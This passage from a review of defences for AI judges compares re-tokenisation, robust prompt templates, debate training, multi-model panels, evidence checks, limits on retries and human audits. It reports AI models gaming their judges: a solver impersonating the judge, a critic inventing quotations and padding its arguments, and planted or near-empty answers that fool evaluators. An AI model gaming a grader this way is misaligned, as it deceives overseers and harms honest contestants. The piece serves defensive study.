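Li and colleagues tested seven general defences against their 15 manipulations, mainly with OpenChat 3.5, a small older model, as the judge. Re-tokenisation was the most effective. It splits words into unusual pieces, so the model receives the same text as a different sequence of tokens. This can disrupt manipulations that depend on an exact sequence.

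Re-tokenisation cut the manipulations' average success rate from 59.7% to 16.7%. But one manipulation, which combined several kinds of planted text, still succeeded every time, and another succeeded in 90% of cases. A contestant needs only one method that works, so the average overstates the protection. Re-tokenisation may also harm honest contestants, since earlier research found that it can make models worse at handling ordinary text. Repeating the judge's instructions after the submission, or adding a warning to them, left the success rate above 60%.

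The best of the three detectors was a language model asked whether an answer had been manipulated. It was right 65.7% of the time on an equal mix of manipulated and honest answers. The figures imply that it flagged 10 of the 30 honest ones. At the same rates, an employer who used it on 1,000 résumés, 10 of them manipulated, would catch six or seven of the 10 and wrongly flag about 330 honest applicants. In the test, the model caught only 13% of the answers produced by one method that rewrites a submission in response to scores. The other two detectors, which looked for text with high perplexity, were right about 50% of the time and flagged more than half of the honest answers.

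Li and colleagues also searched for a more robust prompt template. They divided common templates into six parts, such as the judge's role, the criteria and whether the judge must write its own answer first. They then changed one part at a time and kept the version that resisted manipulation best. Across four small judges, the new template's average failure rate was 7.1%, compared with 19% to 25% for the three common templates.

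The improvement was uneven. OpenChat, the judge used for the search, still did better with the existing Arena-Hard template (2.1% against 6.1%), and Mistral 7B failed 38% of the time against the strongest manipulation. All these tests used translations, so an operator would have to repeat the search for other tasks and check that the result still works well on ordinary submissions.

### Training the judge on its known mistakes

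A developer can also retrain a judge on submissions that fooled it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges trained to reject ten known near-empty answers accepted almost none of them, while GPT-4o accepted one of them up to 35% of the time. This is a large improvement on a specific weakness, but the test used only those ten answers.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) found that the ten answers considerably understate the weakness of ordinary judges, which suggests that training on them may not protect judges against other answers. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked single patterns by rule, models in training soon found another. A developer could use their exposure measure to decide which patterns to train against first, but only among patterns already known.

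### Training a critic along with the contestant

Debate training gives the contestant an opponent that learns at the same time, so it doesn't need a list of known tricks, which would eventually go out of date. Kenton and colleagues used it on the competition-style mathematics described earlier. One copy of the model, the solver, writes a solution, and another, the critic, argues that it is wrong. The weaker judge reads both and gives eight verdicts. If six favour the solver, the solver scores 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each gains only at the other's expense.

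Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge, doing so in about 90% of its answers when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them later. With a critic, the researchers did not see this behaviour, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy rose by about 2 points, to 74.7%, which closed nearly half of the gap to training with a program that checks the answers. Accuracy also no longer fell after its peak. This is the more useful result, because a developer without an answer key can't see when the peak has passed, and stopping at the right moment would be largely luck.

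This is a stronger test than most because the solver kept adapting while the critic was in place. But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials, the judge favoured length, so the critic's arguments grew longer until it won almost every debate. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning step by step, the critic won by inventing quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply helped to correct this.

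A critic rewarded for winning is a risk to honest contestants. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but during training they stopped doing so and looked for trivial faults instead. Training also takes longer, partly because only half of each batch is used to train the solver.

Simpler versions did not work. The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it judged one, although comparing pairs had been safer in Li and colleagues' tests of fixed judges. A critic that did not learn along with the solver did not help, so an employer probably could not get the same protection by adding a ready-made critic to a hiring system. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, where it is easier to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one than it is in an essay or a job application.

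### Why a panel with shared errors adds little

An operator who can't improve a judge might ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three judges each err on 10% of cases, independently of one another, a panel that decides by majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three err on the same cases, the panel is wrong 10% of the time, and the operator pays for two extra judges without improving accuracy.

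Real panels are closer to the bad case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers, each with a known better answer. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The researchers estimate how many independent judges a panel of n is worth with

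n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here ρ was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have reached about 98%.

Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with each other (correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). Small open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones. But a panel of 11 that mixed the two groups was right on only 91.5% of these pairs, less often than the three leading models, because its weaker members also voted. On a second set of 300 pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often than the three leading models (71.3% against 68.0%).

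Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, on questions that each had answers from 100 people. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges. It was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of counting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

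Other tasks give similar results. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

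None of these judges faced a contestant trying to fool it. A panel should help more against a trick that works on only one model, because the others can outvote it. But Zhou's experiment showed that answers trained to score well with one judge can also fool judges from other model families. An operator can't rule this out by measuring the correlation between judges on ordinary submissions. Hossain and colleagues found that when a manipulation fools only part of a panel, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority vote becomes less reliable.

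Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a submission makes manipulation harder, but it also rejects more good work from honest contestants. If three independent judges each wrongly reject 10% of good submissions, a unanimous rule rejects 27% of them.

### Checking claims against evidence

Judges on a panel can still share a false belief about a submission. Checking the contestant's claims against an independent record avoids relying on the judges' opinions. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* had such a record, but false explanations still misled them.

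The researchers warned the judges not to trust the explanations. With the warning, false progress claims raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 18 percentage points instead of 27, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 3 instead of 7.5. A rubric listing what the agent had to achieve, a majority vote over repeated verdicts, and more time to reason each helped some judges, but none of these removed the problem.

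The judges that were hardest to fool also rejected more real successes. Strong warnings, or removing the explanations, lowered the share of real successes that judges recognised by 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers concluded that the defences mostly made the judges stricter, without making them better at telling real progress from false claims. They called for judges that check each claim against the record, but did not build one.

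Results are better when a program can do the checking, as with the supplied security tests in Gong and colleagues' study of code review. Finding an equivalent for other work is difficult. An employer can confirm a nursing licence with the body that issued it, but no register records whether someone writes clearly or has good judgement.

### Limits on feedback and retries

An operator can also make it harder for contestants to learn from verdicts. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes how Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, divides its test data in two. Contestants see their scores on one part during the competition, but the final ranking depends on their scores on the other part, which they learn only at the end. Tuning a submission to quirks of the first part therefore does little to improve its final rank.

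Hidden data becomes a less reliable test if an operator keeps reporting scores on it. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks. They acknowledged a real risk that entries had become fitted to those tasks, even though no contestant had seen them.

More detailed feedback makes a judge easier to exploit. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) simulated a contestant who submits random guesses and then combines the ones that happened to score well. The combination looks accurate on the reused data but has no advantage on new data. The more criteria the simulated leaderboard scored, the larger this false advantage became, until the contestant ran out of submissions. Separate scores for each criterion also show honest contestants what to improve, so an operator has to choose between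 helping them and protecting the judge.

Limits on the number of tries are easy to evade. The organisers of a series of computer-vision competitions capped how often each entrant could get a score. According to *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025), they saw some evidence that entrants had registered several accounts, but could not prove it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a cap therefore has to come with an identity check. It cites arXiv, which in 2026 limited each submitter to two submissions a month.

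If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of bad submissions, an agent limited to two independent tries per account has about a 10% chance of getting a bad submission accepted. Using five accounts gives it ten tries and raises that chance to about 40%. A strict cap on tries also stops honest contestants from correcting their mistakes.

### Changing criteria and human audits

Changing the criteria between rounds should make earlier verdicts less useful to contestants. There seem to be no direct tests of this with automated judges, and the closest practice with a track record is Kaggle's use of hidden data. New criteria would probably work best against a contestant that has memorised what the old ones rewarded. They would not remove a judge's bias towards bullet points or its tendency to follow planted text, since the same model would still be judging. A reward-seeking model, such as the late version of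 o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied, might also adapt to new criteria quickly. Honest contestants would also know less about what to aim for, and scores from different rounds would no longer be comparable.

Theory supports human audits, but the evidence for them has a similar gap. The main practical question is which verdicts people should check. Kohli mentions Trust or Escalate, a method by Jung and colleagues that sends a case to a person when the judge's confidence is low. This saves effort, but a successful manipulation may leave the judge confident. Checking only cases where a panel disagrees has the same weakness. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions, and an auditor who checked only split votes would have missed the 29 unanimous verdicts that were wrong.

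Random audits can catch such cases but need to be large. If 1% of accepted submissions are manipulated, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them 37% of the time. An operator could use the audited cases to estimate and correct the judge's errors, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

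Audits also depend on whether people can recognise a good submission, and the assessors in Mu and colleagues' hiring study often disagreed. People can confirm that a résumé contains hidden text more easily than they can judge its quality. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person instead of rejecting them automatically, which reduces the harm to honest applicants whose templates set off a filter.

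### The defences compared

| Defence | Weakness addressed | Strongest test passed | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Hidden text and planted instructions | Cut success from 100% to 16.7% with a simulated judge | Paraphrased instructions in visible text |
| Comparing visible and extracted text | Hidden text | 86% to 93% of flags correct on real résumés | False claims in visible text |
| Separating instructions from submissions | Planted instructions | No successes in 72 attempts with a simulated judge | Markers did not help a real model |
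| Detecting persuasion | Listings that argue for themselves | Blocked 449 of 467 successful manipulations, with 1.2% false alarms | Short texts and inflated relevance |
| Re-tokenisation | Planted or optimised text | Cut average success from 60% to 17% across 15 manipulations | Two manipulations still succeeded 90% to 100% of the time |
| Better prompt template | Planted text | Average failure rate of 7% across four small judges | One judge still failed 38% of the time; translations only |
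| Training on known empty answers | Near-empty answers | Almost no acceptance of ten known answers | Answers outside the training set |
| Debate training | Reward hacking during training | Judge stayed accurate much longer while the solver adapted | Critic can exploit the judge; mathematics only |
| Length-controlled scoring | Verbosity bias | Narrowed a model's range of scores from 41 to 10 points | Needs many verdicts per contestant |
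| Panels of different models | Errors specific to one judge | 93.3% accuracy on ordinary answers, about 1 point above the members' average | Shared errors |
| Withholding descriptions and comments | Misleading claims about code | Restored detection in 33 planted code changes | Misleading code |
| Running a test | False claims about code | Caught 29 of 33 missed cases and approved all 33 genuine fixes | Needs a test for the right flaw |
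| Limits on feedback and retries | Learning from verdicts | No direct test with an automated judge | Extra accounts and private copies |
| Changing criteria | Submissions fitted to old criteria | No direct test | Biases of the underlying model |
| Human audits | Any error a person can recognise | No direct test | Rare manipulations and work without ground truth |
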